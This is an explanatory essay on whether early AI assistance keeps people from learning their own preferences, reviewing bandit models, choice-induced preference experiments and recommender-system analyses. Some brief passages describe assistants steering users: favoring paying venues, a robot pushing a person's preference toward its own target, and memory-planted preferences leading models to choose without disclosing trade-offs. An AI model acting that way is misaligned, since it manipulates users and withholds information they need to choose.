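# Does AI Assistance Stop People from Learning Their Own Preferences and Judgments?

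## How help could prevent people from learning what they want

AI assistants answer questions, recommend options and increasingly book, buy and schedule on people's behalf. People often learn what they like and think by doing these tasks themselves. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have therefore asked whether an assistant that steps in early could serve someone well but leave them unsure of what they like or think.

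Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows none of the restaurants, and an assistant books every dinner for her. It uses reviews and the habits of thousands of people like her, and the dinners are good, probably better than the ones she would have found herself. A year later a friend visits and asks where they should eat. She may know exactly, because she has eaten about three hundred dinners and could notice which ones she enjoyed. Or she may have no idea whether she likes noisy places or just tolerates them, what she would pay extra for, or how to choose. People disagree about which outcome is more likely, and about whether the same thing happens with a career, a medical treatment or a moral question.

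### Preferences and judgments

A preference is what a person would choose or value among options. The word covers tastes (Thai food over Italian), priorities (a short commute over a large apartment) and moral values. Some economists use it more narrowly. For example, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) treat "preference" and "taste" as synonyms in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*.

A judgment is a person's own assessment of what is true, good or worth doing, and the word also covers the ability to reach one. The newcomer's liking for quiet restaurants is a preference, while her conclusion from reading a menu that a place is overpriced is a judgment. She could become an excellent judge of kitchens without ever working out what she wants from an evening, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Researchers know much more about how help affects skill and judgment than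 about how it affects preferences. A test of skill usually has right answers to score against, which researchers don't have when they study what the newcomer likes.

### Discovering a preference and constructing one

In preference discovery, a person learns through experience about a taste they already have. Chapman and Gneezy give the example of someone who finds the idea of raw fish unappealing until they try sushi and love it. Discovery can take one try or much longer, because some activities become enjoyable only with mastery. Downhill skiing frightens most beginners, who need lessons before they can find out whether they like it. Chapman and Gneezy distinguish discovery from an acquired taste, which grows with repeated exposure, and from a habit, which can keep someone swimming because getting to the pool has become easy, whether or not they like swimming any more than before.

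*Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), by the economist Charles Plott, proposes a strong version of the idea that people discover their preferences. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes this "discovered preference hypothesis" as the view that everyone has coherent underlying preferences. It holds that biases distort choices in unfamiliar tasks, but that with enough incentive and experience people come to choose what they wanted all along. Sugden and several colleagues tested this around the turn of the century. Even after repeated practice with real incentives, their participants often kept violating expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. An assistant may therefore not be responsible for all of a person's confusion about what they want, since some of it may have persisted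 even if they had practiced choosing without help.

In preference construction, by contrast, a person forms a preference while choosing, having had no settled one before. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the experiments behind this view. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a preference that already existed, they should have set the higher price on the bet they chose.

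Slovic applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. *Values and preferences* (2011) distinguishes two meanings of "constructed". A constructed preference can be one that changes with the context, as practically all preferences do, or one that the person works out, to a greater or lesser degree, while choosing. Only the second meaning matters here, because an assistant might work out the preference for the person.

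People probably form many of their preferences as they choose, and those preferences become stable later. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, compare a first-time parent, who can't tell whether a heavy stroller is stable or just a nuisance, with a parent who has owned a heavy one and now looks only at light ones. If they are right, the newcomer's own choices shape her preferences most during her first months in the city, which is also when the assistant starts helping her choose.

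Early help has different effects in the two cases. Where there is a taste to discover, it may not matter who chose the restaurant. If the newcomer would love Ethiopian food, she will find out when she tastes it. The only danger is that the assistant never takes her to an Ethiopian restaurant, but it might just as easily take her somewhere she would never have gone. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) make this point in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* with a desk-organizing robot that shows its owner new arrangements.

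When a preference is still unformed, it may matter a good deal who makes the choice. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012), 39 students rated vacation destinations. About half then chose between pairs of destinations, while a computer picked at random for the rest. Students who chose between two places they had rated equally rated their picks higher afterwards, and still did about three years later. Ratings of the computer's picks did not rise. Part of the increase reflected preferences the students already had, but choosing also contributed.

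Critics had argued that studies of this kind mistake existing preferences for new ones. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* addressed this objection by using blind choices, which existing preferences could not guide, and the ratings still changed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, pooled experiments designed to avoid the flaw and reached the conclusion in its title. Still, these experiments differ from the newcomer's dinners. In the vacation study, nobody went on any of the vacations, and the computer chose at random, whereas an assistant tries to choose well. Only 18 of the students came back for the later ratings. Liking something more because one picked it may also be self-justification rather than learning.

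When a person hasn't yet formed a preference, there is nothing for them to discover. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys on environmental values should work as "architects" of those values rather than "archaeologists" who uncover existing ones. An assistant that helps with an unsettled choice is also in a position to shape the person's preference, whether or not its designers intended this. *Vision* (2026), an essay on assistants that act without waiting for a request, suggests that a future system might recognize when "no single stable preference exists" and stop trying to identify one.

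### The claim in four steps

The worry about early help amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. People learn some preferences and judgments only through their own choices and the results.
2. An early-acting assistant, meaning a system that answers, selects or acts before the person has tried or thought about the options, reduces or narrows that experience.
3. Nothing else the assistant provides makes up for the loss.
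4. The gap persists, and it shows when the person must choose alone or tell the assistant what to do.

The chain fails if any link does, and each link is open to doubt.

The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in its first claim, but people also learn what they like from what others serve them, from friends, from books and from thinking. The claim looks weakest for simple tastes, such as a taste for sushi, and stronger for tastes that require skill first, preferences people form by weighing one thing against another, and judgments that take practice.

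Whether an assistant that acts early narrows a person's experience depends on what she would have done without it. Exploration means trying options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them, and people left alone may do very little of it. Without an assistant, the newcomer might have eaten at the pizzeria downstairs all year. The amount of experience is also a poor guide to how much she learns from it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people can consume a great deal and learn little if the same things always come together. If every quiet restaurant the assistant books is also expensive, the newcomer cannot easily tell whether she is enjoying the quiet or the more expensive cooking.

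Developers are trying to build systems that can act early. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learns from simulated users before it meets a real one, which gives it a "strong cold start" in deciding when and how to intervene. Assistants can also take over the weighing of options without being asked. They save notes about their users, and a saved preference such as "keep it brief" can later be applied to questions the user did not have in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested two models and found that, when their memory was neutral, neither ever picked an option for the user without giving the trade-off. After a preference was planted, 80–95% of answers picked an option without giving it. A user who gets such an answer loses the experience of choosing and isn't told that there was a trade-off.

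The assistant might make up for the loss by offering more variety than the person would have found, explaining its choices, or freeing up time for exploring something else. It might also ask good questions, and answering them could make the person think, though developers do not necessarily aim for that effect. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method for questioning new users efficiently, and names "helping users form preferences they have not yet considered" as something it does not address.

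How much the newcomer loses also depends on how long any gap lasts. She might catch up in two weeks of choosing for herself, in which case she has lost little. Researchers who model such losses define "regret" as the total value someone loses by not always taking the best option. Counterfactual regret is the value that a person who relies on an algorithm would lose if they chose alone. It can be large even while the person is losing nothing, because the algorithm is still choosing well. Even if the algorithm is always available, the newcomer needs some of the same self-knowledge to tell it what she wants and notice when it chooses wrongly for her.

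### Not learning, being influenced and losing a skill

People who worry about assistants often confuse three different harms. The first is never learning a preference. A newcomer who lets an assistant choose restaurants for a year may still be unable to say whether she likes noisy ones. The second is influence. If the assistant favors steakhouses, perhaps because they pay for bookings, she may come to love steak. She then knows what she likes, so any complaint must be about how she came to like it. The third is losing a skill. If she was good at reading menus when she arrived but stopped reading them, she may be bad at it a year later.

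Losing a skill, being influenced by the assistant, and never learning a preference can all lead someone to choose differently or worse once the assistant is gone, so a study needs the right comparison to tell them apart. To show that a person lost a skill, researchers must have measured it before the help began. Influence should move people toward whatever the assistant favored. To show that someone never learned a preference, researchers must compare them with similar people who had the chance to learn it and did.

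In their model, Della Lena and colleagues distinguish between stopping a consumer from learning her tastes and steering her beliefs about them. A seller who knows what she wrongly believes about her tastes can offer her combinations of goods that match her expectations on average, so her beliefs don't change. The seller can instead surprise her pleasantly in a way that makes the source hard to identify, and she may then credit goods she already overrates.

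### Terms from research on memory and teaching

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the example of programming a phone to remind you of an appointment.

Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone, while the learner still does much of the work. Fading is withdrawing that help as the learner improves. A desirable difficulty is an obstacle that lowers performance during practice but improves later retention or transfer (the ability to use what one has learned on new problems). Psychologists and education researchers developed these ideas mainly for memory and skills, and how far they apply to tastes and values is an open question.

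### The evidence and the ideal test

Several kinds of research are relevant to the four steps. Formal models show what would follow if people learned in a particular way, but not whether they do. In laboratory studies, researchers watch people discover their tastes, usually without AI. In randomized trials, some participants get AI help and then lose it, but most of these trials measure skills. Studies of everyday use record real behavior, but they can't easily establish what the same people would have done without an assistant. Philosophers ask whether finding out for oneself matters even when someone else would have chosen just as well. Designers have tried assistants that hold back or ask first.

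An ideal test would recruit people who are new to something, such as a city's restaurants, and randomly assign them to an assistant that acts from the first day, the same assistant after a delay, or no assistant. Another group could receive exactly the meals that the unassisted group chose, to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of eating. The researchers would record what everyone tried. Then, without assistance, everyone would choose for themselves, predict how much they would enjoy places they had not tried, and write instructions for an assistant. The researchers would compare the predictions and instructions with how much people enjoyed the results, then repeat the tests months later to see whether any gap between the groups had closed.

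The design of Hoeffler and Ariely's first study, from 1999, suits this question. They asked 84 students to judge something unfamiliar, annoying noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned toward payment. In the opening stage, some students only read descriptions of the noises, while others also heard them. A third group chose between pairs in which one option was plainly better, and a fourth chose between pairs that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made the same 45 comparisons among ten new noises. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced trade-offs.

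The study involved no assistant. It also measured how stable and strong people's preferences were, which is not quite the same as self-knowledge, because a person can be consistently wrong about what they will enjoy. But if someone has only just constructed a preference, there may be no earlier taste to be wrong about, and stability may be close to the best measure available.

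## A mathematical model of helping someone who does not yet know what they like

Without running such a test, researchers can write down a rule for how a person learns, pair that imaginary person with an imaginary assistant, and work out what happens. The usual starting point is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different average rates. She doesn't know the rates, and she learns about a machine only by playing it. She may miss a better machine if she always plays the one that has paid best so far, but she wastes money on bad ones if she keeps trying them all. A newcomer choosing restaurants has the same problem, with enjoyment in place of money.

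In symbols, option k gives a random reward whose average is μₖ, and the best option's average is μ⋆. If someone has picked option k a total of nₖ times after T rounds, their regret is

R(T) = Σₖ (μ⋆ − μₖ) × nₖ

Choosing a dinner worth 0.5 on average, when one worth 0.7 was available, adds 0.2 to regret. A strategy is "consistent" if regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Total regret still grows, because learning which option is best requires trying worse ones. On some bandits, total regret under even the best strategy grows with the logarithm of T.

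Chan and colleagues added a robot to this problem. Each round of their assistive multi-armed bandit has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on what they have tried so far and how it turned out.
2. The robot carries out that option or a different one. It has a record of the requests and of its own choices, but not of the rewards.
3. The person sees which option the robot picked and experiences the reward.

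The robot's designers want it to keep regret low, so it has to infer what the person likes from requests made while the person is still finding out. The averages μₖ never change, so the person's tastes are fixed from the start. The model therefore covers how people discover their preferences but not how they construct them.

### What the robot can infer from requests

Proposition 1 in the paper is about someone who already knows what they like and occasionally slips. In every round they ask for option k with a fixed probability fₖ, and for the best option with a higher probability f⋆. Suppose the robot simply carries out whatever they have requested most often. Its total expected regret is then at most

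Σₖ (μ⋆ − μₖ) / (√f⋆ − √fₖ)²

where the sum runs over the inferior options. T does not appear, so the loss stays below a fixed amount however long the game lasts. This works because the slips are independent of one another. The chance that an inferior option leads the tally after t rounds is at most e^(−t(√f⋆ − √fₖ)²), which falls so quickly that the expected number of mistakes is finite.

The requests of someone who is still learning depend on one another, because one disappointing evening can change every later request. Under Proposition 2, a robot can still help as long as the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The robot reserves some rounds for each option and imposes that option in them, whatever the person requests. The reserved rounds never run out, but they become rare enough that their share of all rounds falls to zero. In the other rounds, the robot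 chooses the option the person has requested most often. The person therefore keeps trying every option, so their averages approach the true values and they come to request the best option most often. R(T)/T goes to zero even though the robot never observes a reward.

Chan and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that without the reserved rounds, the person and robot are inconsistent in some bandits, meaning that regret per round does not shrink to zero. The person here is a greedy learner, who always asks for the option with the best average so far, and the robot always picks the option requested most often. There are two options, and the value of only one is known. Once the person asks for the known option in a round when the robot also picks it, both will pick it forever, because the person learns nothing new about the other option and each request adds to the known option's lead. The probability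 of an unlucky start that leads to this is above zero.

### An illustration with two restaurants

The numbers in this example are invented. A good evening counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The newcomer knows that she has a good evening at the pizzeria downstairs half the time, so going there has an average value of 0.5. She would have a good evening 70% of the time at a nearby Ethiopian restaurant, but she has never been. She goes once, with a 30% chance of a bad evening.

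If that happens, her average for the Ethiopian restaurant is 0, so she asks for the pizzeria. But she knows that one visit proves little, so she still asks for the Ethiopian restaurant about once in twenty dinners. The robot books whatever she has requested most often, because its designers assumed that users know what they like but sometimes press the wrong button.

After a few dinners the pizzeria leads the tally. When she asks for the Ethiopian restaurant again, around the twentieth dinner, the robot treats the request as a slip and books the pizzeria. She learns nothing about Ethiopian food, so her estimate stays at 0 and her requests don't change. Over 200 dinners she asks for the Ethiopian restaurant about eleven times and eats there once. The robot's record, roughly 189 requests to 11, looks just like that of a pizza lover who slips 5% of the time.

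She loses 0.2 points at each of 199 dinners, or about 40 points out of a possible 140. Since a bad first visit happens three times in ten, the average loss across newcomers like her is about 12 points. If someone knew her favorite and made a mistake 5% of the time, the formula in Proposition 1 would cap the robot's total expected loss at about 0.35 points, no matter how many dinners she ate. The same rule does almost no harm to the person who knows her favorite but a lot of harm to the newcomer with a bad first visit, and the robot can't tell them apart by counting requests.

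Without the robot, she would have gone back to the Ethiopian restaurant. If her second and third visits, at dinners 21 and 41, both went well (a 0.49 chance), her average for it would rise to two thirds and she would switch, having lost about 8 points. With worse luck, she would need longer. If someone takes the robot away after 200 dinners, she knows no more about Ethiopian food than she did after the first, but she can start catching up at her next retry.

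Her retries were also the best evidence the robot had. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that someone watching a learner can estimate how good the options are from the learner's exploration phase. The trade-off is that the observer gets less information when the learner explores less. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) instead presents a method for recovering what the learner currently believes, which works only while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner picks the same option almost every time, their choices fit very different beliefs about the alternatives. A designer who wants an assistant to understand its user therefore has a practical reason to let the user experiment.

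### Getting stuck without any help

Proposition 4 is weaker evidence against assistants than the restaurant example might suggest, because a greedy learner can also get stuck without an assistant. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a textbook, gives an example in which a greedy strategy tries each option once and then has a 1/4 chance of sticking with the worse one forever. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures as typical of greedy learning and cites proofs that they happen with substantial probability even when the learner starts with many samples of each option.

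So in Proposition 4 the robot fails to help someone who might have failed without it. The newcomer in the illustration does retry, so the robot is what stops her from learning. For someone who would have eaten at the pizzeria all year anyway, a robot that follows the most frequent request changes little, and a robot with reserved rounds would be a clear improvement.

Exploring also isn't always worth it. Consistency concerns what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but a person has only a limited number of dinners. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) points out that a strategy that keeps exploring loses some reward throughout, while a greedy one loses a lot only when it settles on the wrong option. The paper proposes staying greedy but requiring more evidence before giving up on an option. The newcomer would go back to the Ethiopian restaurant once or twice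 soon after the bad evening, and then trust her averages. An assistant could help by booking a second visit.

### The simulations

Chan and colleagues also simulated the effect of assistance with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave 1 point with some fixed probability and otherwise 0, and the computer drew the probabilities at random for each run. Someone who always chose the best option would collect about 40 points on average. The researchers simulated people with several standard learning rules. For each rule, they trained a neural network to act as the robot, and they trained another for a person who already knows the best option but occasionally makes a mistake. They then tested the robots with each simulated person, averaging regret over 100,000 runs. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

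| Simulated person | How they choose | Robot trained for this learner | Robot trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Best average so far, but a random option one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats an option that just paid, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | Picks each option with the probability that it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
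| UCL (upper credible limit) | Favors options that look good or are still uncertain, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | Balances trying and using options almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The epsilon-greedy learner resembles the newcomer, occasionally retrying options in a way that looks like a mistake. A robot that takes learning into account raises this learner's score by 2.13 points. A robot trained for someone who already knows what they like lowers it by 3.95 points, about a tenth of what a perfect chooser would collect. In four of the five cases, wrongly assuming that the simulated person knew their preferences left them worse off than having no robot.

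The exception is the UCL learner, who gains 1.28 points even from the robot with the wrong assumption. One likely reason is that this learner tries uncertain options early, so its most frequent request is usually a good one, and the robot then filters out some of the randomness in its requests. UCL is the only rule in the table that researchers proposed as a description of how people behave in bandit problems. If people behave more like UCL than epsilon-greedy, an assistant that ignores learning may do them less harm than most of the table suggests.

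Designers also need to account for how the person learns. A robot trained for Thompson sampling left the epsilon-greedy learner 2.18 points worse off. The robot trained for an epsilon-greedy learner was more versatile and helped all of the first four learners in the table. It left the Gittins learner about a point worse off, but that learner had almost nothing to gain from help. Even the robot trained for the Gittins learner caused it a small loss, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training, since a robot can always do as well as the person by copying every request.

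### Good results for someone who learns nothing

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for a person alone. It uses only the result of the last round, so it never settles on the best option and its regret grows in proportion to T. But a person who follows it gains more from assistance than any other learner in the table, because their choices reveal the rewards when these are 0 or 1. If the person asks for the same option again, the robot can infer that the last reward was 1, and if they switch, that it was 0. The robot therefore has the same information as if it had observed the rewards, and it can run the best known strategy itself. Proposition 5 shows that the pair can then achieve the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit. In the simulations this pair had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner working alone.

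Chan and colleagues present this as a result about communication. They show that a robot can do well only if the person's requests carry enough information about the best option. In their simulations, learners whose early choices were more informative had lower regret when the robot helped them.

Even after 1,000 excellent rounds with the robot, the win-stay-lose-shift person remembers only the last one, and without the robot they would do as badly as on the first day. Regret with the robot is nearly as low as it can be, but counterfactual regret, the value they would lose if they chose alone, is as high as ever. The robot didn't cause this, because this person could never have learned. But a designer who looked only at regret couldn't tell this pair from one in which the person had learned exactly what they like. In the model, that knowledge has value only through the rewards it leads to.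 Whether it also has value of its own is a philosophical question.

### When the robot moves first

In the standard version, the person always asks before the robot acts. Chan and colleagues also studied a version in which the robot goes first and either picks an option or lets the person pick. This version is closer to an assistant that acts early. The robot can learn about the person's taste only in rounds when it lets them pick.

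The trained robots first explored on the person's behalf, spreading their picks evenly so that the person got a good estimate of every option. They then let the person choose, observed those choices, and picked the apparent favorite for the remaining rounds. Robots trained for someone who already knows their preferences skipped the exploring, since there was nothing to teach. As in the standard version, help lowered regret for the epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL learners.

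This is a counterexample to the simple form of the worry about early help. The robot acts before the person has tried anything, yet the person learns more because the robot tries a wide range of options. An assistant helping the newcomer this way would book a different cuisine every night for the first month, ask her to choose for the next two weeks, and only then settle into a routine.

The robot in the model, though, helps the person learn what they like because it can find this out only from them. The newcomer's assistant can also use reviews and other people's habits. If those predict her enjoyment well enough, it can skip both the exploring and the observing, and designers who care only about how much she enjoys her dinners have no reason to include either.

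### What happened with real players

These simulations all use algorithms in place of people. The closest human evidence comes from *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a study by some of the same researchers. In it, 52 people played six slot machines for 30 rounds, both alone and with each of four software agents. In each round with an agent, the player named a machine, saw the agent's suggestion, and then chose freely.

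Players immediately switched from their own choice to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions affected later rounds. The best agent explored broadly at first and became greedier toward the end. Players working alone took 5.4 rounds on average to try the machines that agent would have suggested, but fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. With those suggestions, their regret was also lower than either they or the agent achieved alone.

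The results depended on the match between player and agent. Twenty-one of the players naturally explored widely and then settled down. With the best agent, their average regret was 16, compared with 22 for that agent alone. With an agent that explored too little, they did worse than they had without help.

These results suggest that an assistant can change how people explore even when they ignore its advice in the moment. They provide little evidence about help given before a person chooses, because every player had to commit to a choice before seeing the suggestion. Pandya and colleagues also didn't test what players knew about the same machines once the suggestions stopped. Finally, the players were learning how much money each machine paid rather than learning their own tastes.

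### Chan's later criticism, and work since

In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), lead author Lawrence Chan recalls that the project began as a response to an odd assumption in the theory of assistance games, where a person and a robot jointly pursue the person's goals. The theory assumed that people know their own goals, but nobody can be sure whether they like durian or cilantro before trying it. Chan also had in mind people who can't tell whether a course of action is good until they have thought about it more, as with hard questions in moral philosophy. The bandit version can't represent that kind of thinking, because people in it learn only from rewards. Chan thinks narrowing the project to bandits removed most of what had made it interesting.

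Chan still thinks the central idea is right and regards Proposition 4 as the main result. But Chan worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and wrote that the paper would have been much stronger with even a toy application to real human data. Training a neural network to find a good robot also does not address how to build a real assistant that allows for human learning.

Given these criticisms, the model proves only that a certain kind of assistant can stop a certain kind of learner from discovering a taste, and identifies the mechanism. It can't establish how common such assistants or learners are.

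Chan also wrote that no one in AI safety had really built on the paper. Recent theory supports this to some extent. In both *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person still acts on a preference they know and the assistant doesn't. The first lets the preference change from round to round, but the person always knows the current one.

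*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people who are too cautious about risk, and let the robot observe the rewards. A separate line of work, which includes *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), models recommender systems whose users are still learning.

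Chan's simulations had shown that a robot needs the right model of how its user learns. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) didn't choose a learning rule in advance, but estimated one from recordings of 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. The arm pulled to one side, and a robot using the estimated rule planned its movements to teach people about the pull, exaggerating it at first so that they would notice it sooner. Ten other people then tried the arm with and without this teaching. They steered closer to the ideal with it, but didn't report feeling that they had improved or understood the arm any better. Each attempt lasted only about a minute.

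That experiment was about a skill. Tian and colleagues studied preferences only with simulated people, and assumed that the robot had better information than the person. In one case, the person prefers to reach for a cup in a straight line, but the robot has information that grasping from above works better. The robot pushes early and hard, and the person's preference moves toward the robot's. This may be useful when the aim is to pick up a cup. But the robot is changing the person's preference rather than helping them discover it, and the same method would work just as well if the robot's target were wrong for the person.

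*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a closer successor to Chan's work where tastes are concerned, trained language models with simulated users who have only a vague idea of what they want, such as a poem about an animal. These users can't ask for a tabby cat until the model has asked about one or produced a draft that contains one. The model earns a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to a point for long-windedness. Its reward therefore comes mostly from what the user learns, for which Chan's robot earned nothing. The models learned to offer several options while the user was vague and to refine a single draft once the user became specific.

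Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions to help users explore. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 80% is roughly one person. The ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be pleased with a poem without learning anything about their taste in poetry that they could use next time.

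In training, a simulated user discovers a wish as soon as a draft happens to satisfy it. This assumes that seeing the right result is enough to discover a preference, whoever produced the result. The vacation experiment gives a reason to doubt that, because ratings rose only for places that people had picked themselves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users start with no direction and construct what they want during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Their simulated users can't do this, because all their wishes are set before the conversation begins.

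## Models of what users learn when a system recommends

Unlike Chan's robot, a streaming service has other viewers' ratings, and it can often tell that someone will enjoy a film they would not have picked from its description. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo examine how always following such a system's recommendations affects people's knowledge of their own tastes.

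Films are experience goods, meaning products with qualities that people discover only by consuming them. A viewer can look up a film's genre and running time in advance, but not whether the ending will surprise them. Rafieian and Zuo call the qualities people can look up "search features" and the rest "experience features". They describe each film by a list of numbers A, one per feature, and each viewer by a list of weights θ, which give how much that viewer likes each feature. Enjoyment is the weighted sum of the features plus random noise ε, such as the viewer's mood that evening:

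u = θᵀA + ε

The viewer doesn't know θ for certain. They have a best guess μ and a matrix Σ that records how uncertain each part of the guess is. After watching a film with features A and getting enjoyment U from it, they update both, with σ² as the variance of the noise:

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + AAᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

μ_new = Σ_new × (Σ⁻¹μ + AU/σ²)

U appears only in the second line, so how much a film reduces the viewer's uncertainty depends on its features and not on whether they liked it. A viewer can therefore learn as much from a bad film as from a good one.

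The first line also shows why a viewer who watches only one kind of film learns little. Suppose each film has a single feature, such as being a musical or a western, the viewer's variance for each weight starts at 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. One musical cuts the variance for musicals to 0.2, and a second cuts it to 0.11. After ten musicals it is about 0.02, so another would add almost nothing, while the variance for westerns is still 1.

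Rafieian and Zuo compare two kinds of viewers. Self-exploring viewers choose films by Thompson sampling, one of the learning rules in Chan's simulations. They draw a random set of weights from their current beliefs and pick the film whose search features look best under those weights. While they are unsure, the draws vary widely, so they try a range of films. Dependent viewers always watch what the recommender picks.

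Both kinds of viewer update their beliefs in the same way and learn only by watching. A dependent viewer and a self-explorer with the same tastes would learn the same amount from the same films. The model therefore leaves out any effect of the act of choosing, which the vacation experiment suggested may matter. It also treats θ as fixed, so it covers discovering preferences but not constructing them.

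### Why following the recommender pays

The recommender describes each film by r hidden factors, which it estimates from other people's ratings. Those people have watched the films, so the factors reflect experience features as well as search features. For a new viewer, the recommender has to learn only r weights, usually far fewer than there are features.

A self-explorer choosing from search features alone will on average miss the best film by some amount g, however well they know their own tastes. Over T films, their regret is at least gT. The dependent viewer's regret is at most √(2σ²rHT), where H measures how unsure the recommender is at the start about which film suits this viewer best. The gain from following the recommender is therefore at least

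gT − √(2σ²rHT)

The first term grows in proportion to T and the second grows more slowly, so if g is above zero, following the recommender eventually does better. Rafieian and Zuo use σ = 0.5 and r = 40, based on earlier work on film recommendation. With those values, a catalog of 1,000 films, and a recommender that starts with no information about the viewer's tastes, the formula guarantees a gain after about 550 films if g is half a star, or about 140 if g is a whole star. These are worst-case figures, so the gain may come much sooner.

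Rafieian and Zuo call dependence rational because their viewers follow the recommender when it has more information about the films than they do, not because they are lazy, weak-willed or short of time to search. The argument holds even for someone who knows their own tastes perfectly, so depending on a recommender is not in itself a sign of poor self-knowledge.

The result assumes that the self-explorer never uses what they learned about a particular product to choose it again. This fits films, which people mostly watch once, better than other goods. A diner who loved a restaurant can go back, and then the recommender's advantage should shrink. Rafieian and Zuo also assume that the recommender's objective exactly matches the user's. That may not hold, and people who don't know their own preferences are easier to manipulate, which is one reason Rafieian and Zuo care about learning.

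### Measuring what a dependent viewer would lose alone

The idea of counterfactual regret comes from Rafieian and Zuo, who use it to put a price on what dependent viewers fail to learn. In each round they ask which film the viewer would pick alone, given everything they have watched so far. They then add up the shortfalls from the best film:

Counterfactual regret = E[Σₜ (u(A⋆) − u(Ãₜ))]

Here A⋆ is the best film for the viewer, Ãₜ is the film they would have picked if the recommender had been unavailable for round t only, and E is the average over random outcomes. The viewer doesn't watch Ãₜ.

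Counterfactual regret is in the same units as ordinary regret, so a designer can weigh one against the other. The two are equal for self-explorers. Counterfactual regret measures how badly someone would choose on their first evening without the recommender, but not how long they would take to catch up. A viewer who would catch up after five films could have the same score as one who would need five hundred.

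### Simulated viewers and real film ratings

The formulas don't show whether dependent viewers learn less. A recommender has to suggest different films to learn what someone likes, and the viewer might learn enough about their own tastes from that variety. Rafieian and Zuo therefore ran simulations with MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of more than a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films.

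Rafieian and Zuo chose 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films, and set aside 20 of each person's films at random as a test. They described every film by its average rating and the 50 most common tags, such as "great ending" and "good soundtrack". The recommender learned from the ratings of about 5,000 other people and from whatever the viewer had watched so far. Rafieian and Zuo scored each choice among the 20 test films by comparing the real person's rating of the chosen film with that person's highest rating for any of the 20, so they didn't have to estimate how much someone would have liked a film.

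In one comparison, each viewer watched films in the order recorded in the data. The recommender soon chose better than a simulated viewer who knew their own tastes from the start. Knowing their tastes, however, meant knowing the 51 weights that best fit their past ratings. The comparison probably makes the recommender look better than it is, because 50 tags would miss other things a real film lover may know, such as that they can't stand a certain actor or like long films only in winter. Describing films by 20 broader components that captured 80% of the variation in the tags gave similar results.

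The recommender helped people with moderately unusual tastes the most. Average ratings already worked well for people with mainstream tastes, and other people's ratings were a poor guide for people with the most unusual tastes.

To study learning, Rafieian and Zuo let the two kinds of viewers watch different films. All viewers began by believing that only a film's average rating predicted how much they would enjoy it. The self-explorers' beliefs moved away from this starting point faster than the dependent viewers' did, even when both began with better information. Beliefs can move further from a starting point without getting closer to the truth, so the choices among the 20 test films are better evidence.

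On those, dependent viewers did better than self-explorers as long as they followed the recommender, but worse when they had to choose alone. Rafieian and Zuo plot this difference but don't state its size, and a gap of a whole star would be much more worrying than a tenth of a star.

Each simulated viewer could watch only films that the real person had rated. A service with its full catalog could narrow or broaden someone's viewing far more than this recommender did, so the gap could be larger or smaller in practice.

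### Switching the recommender off some of the time

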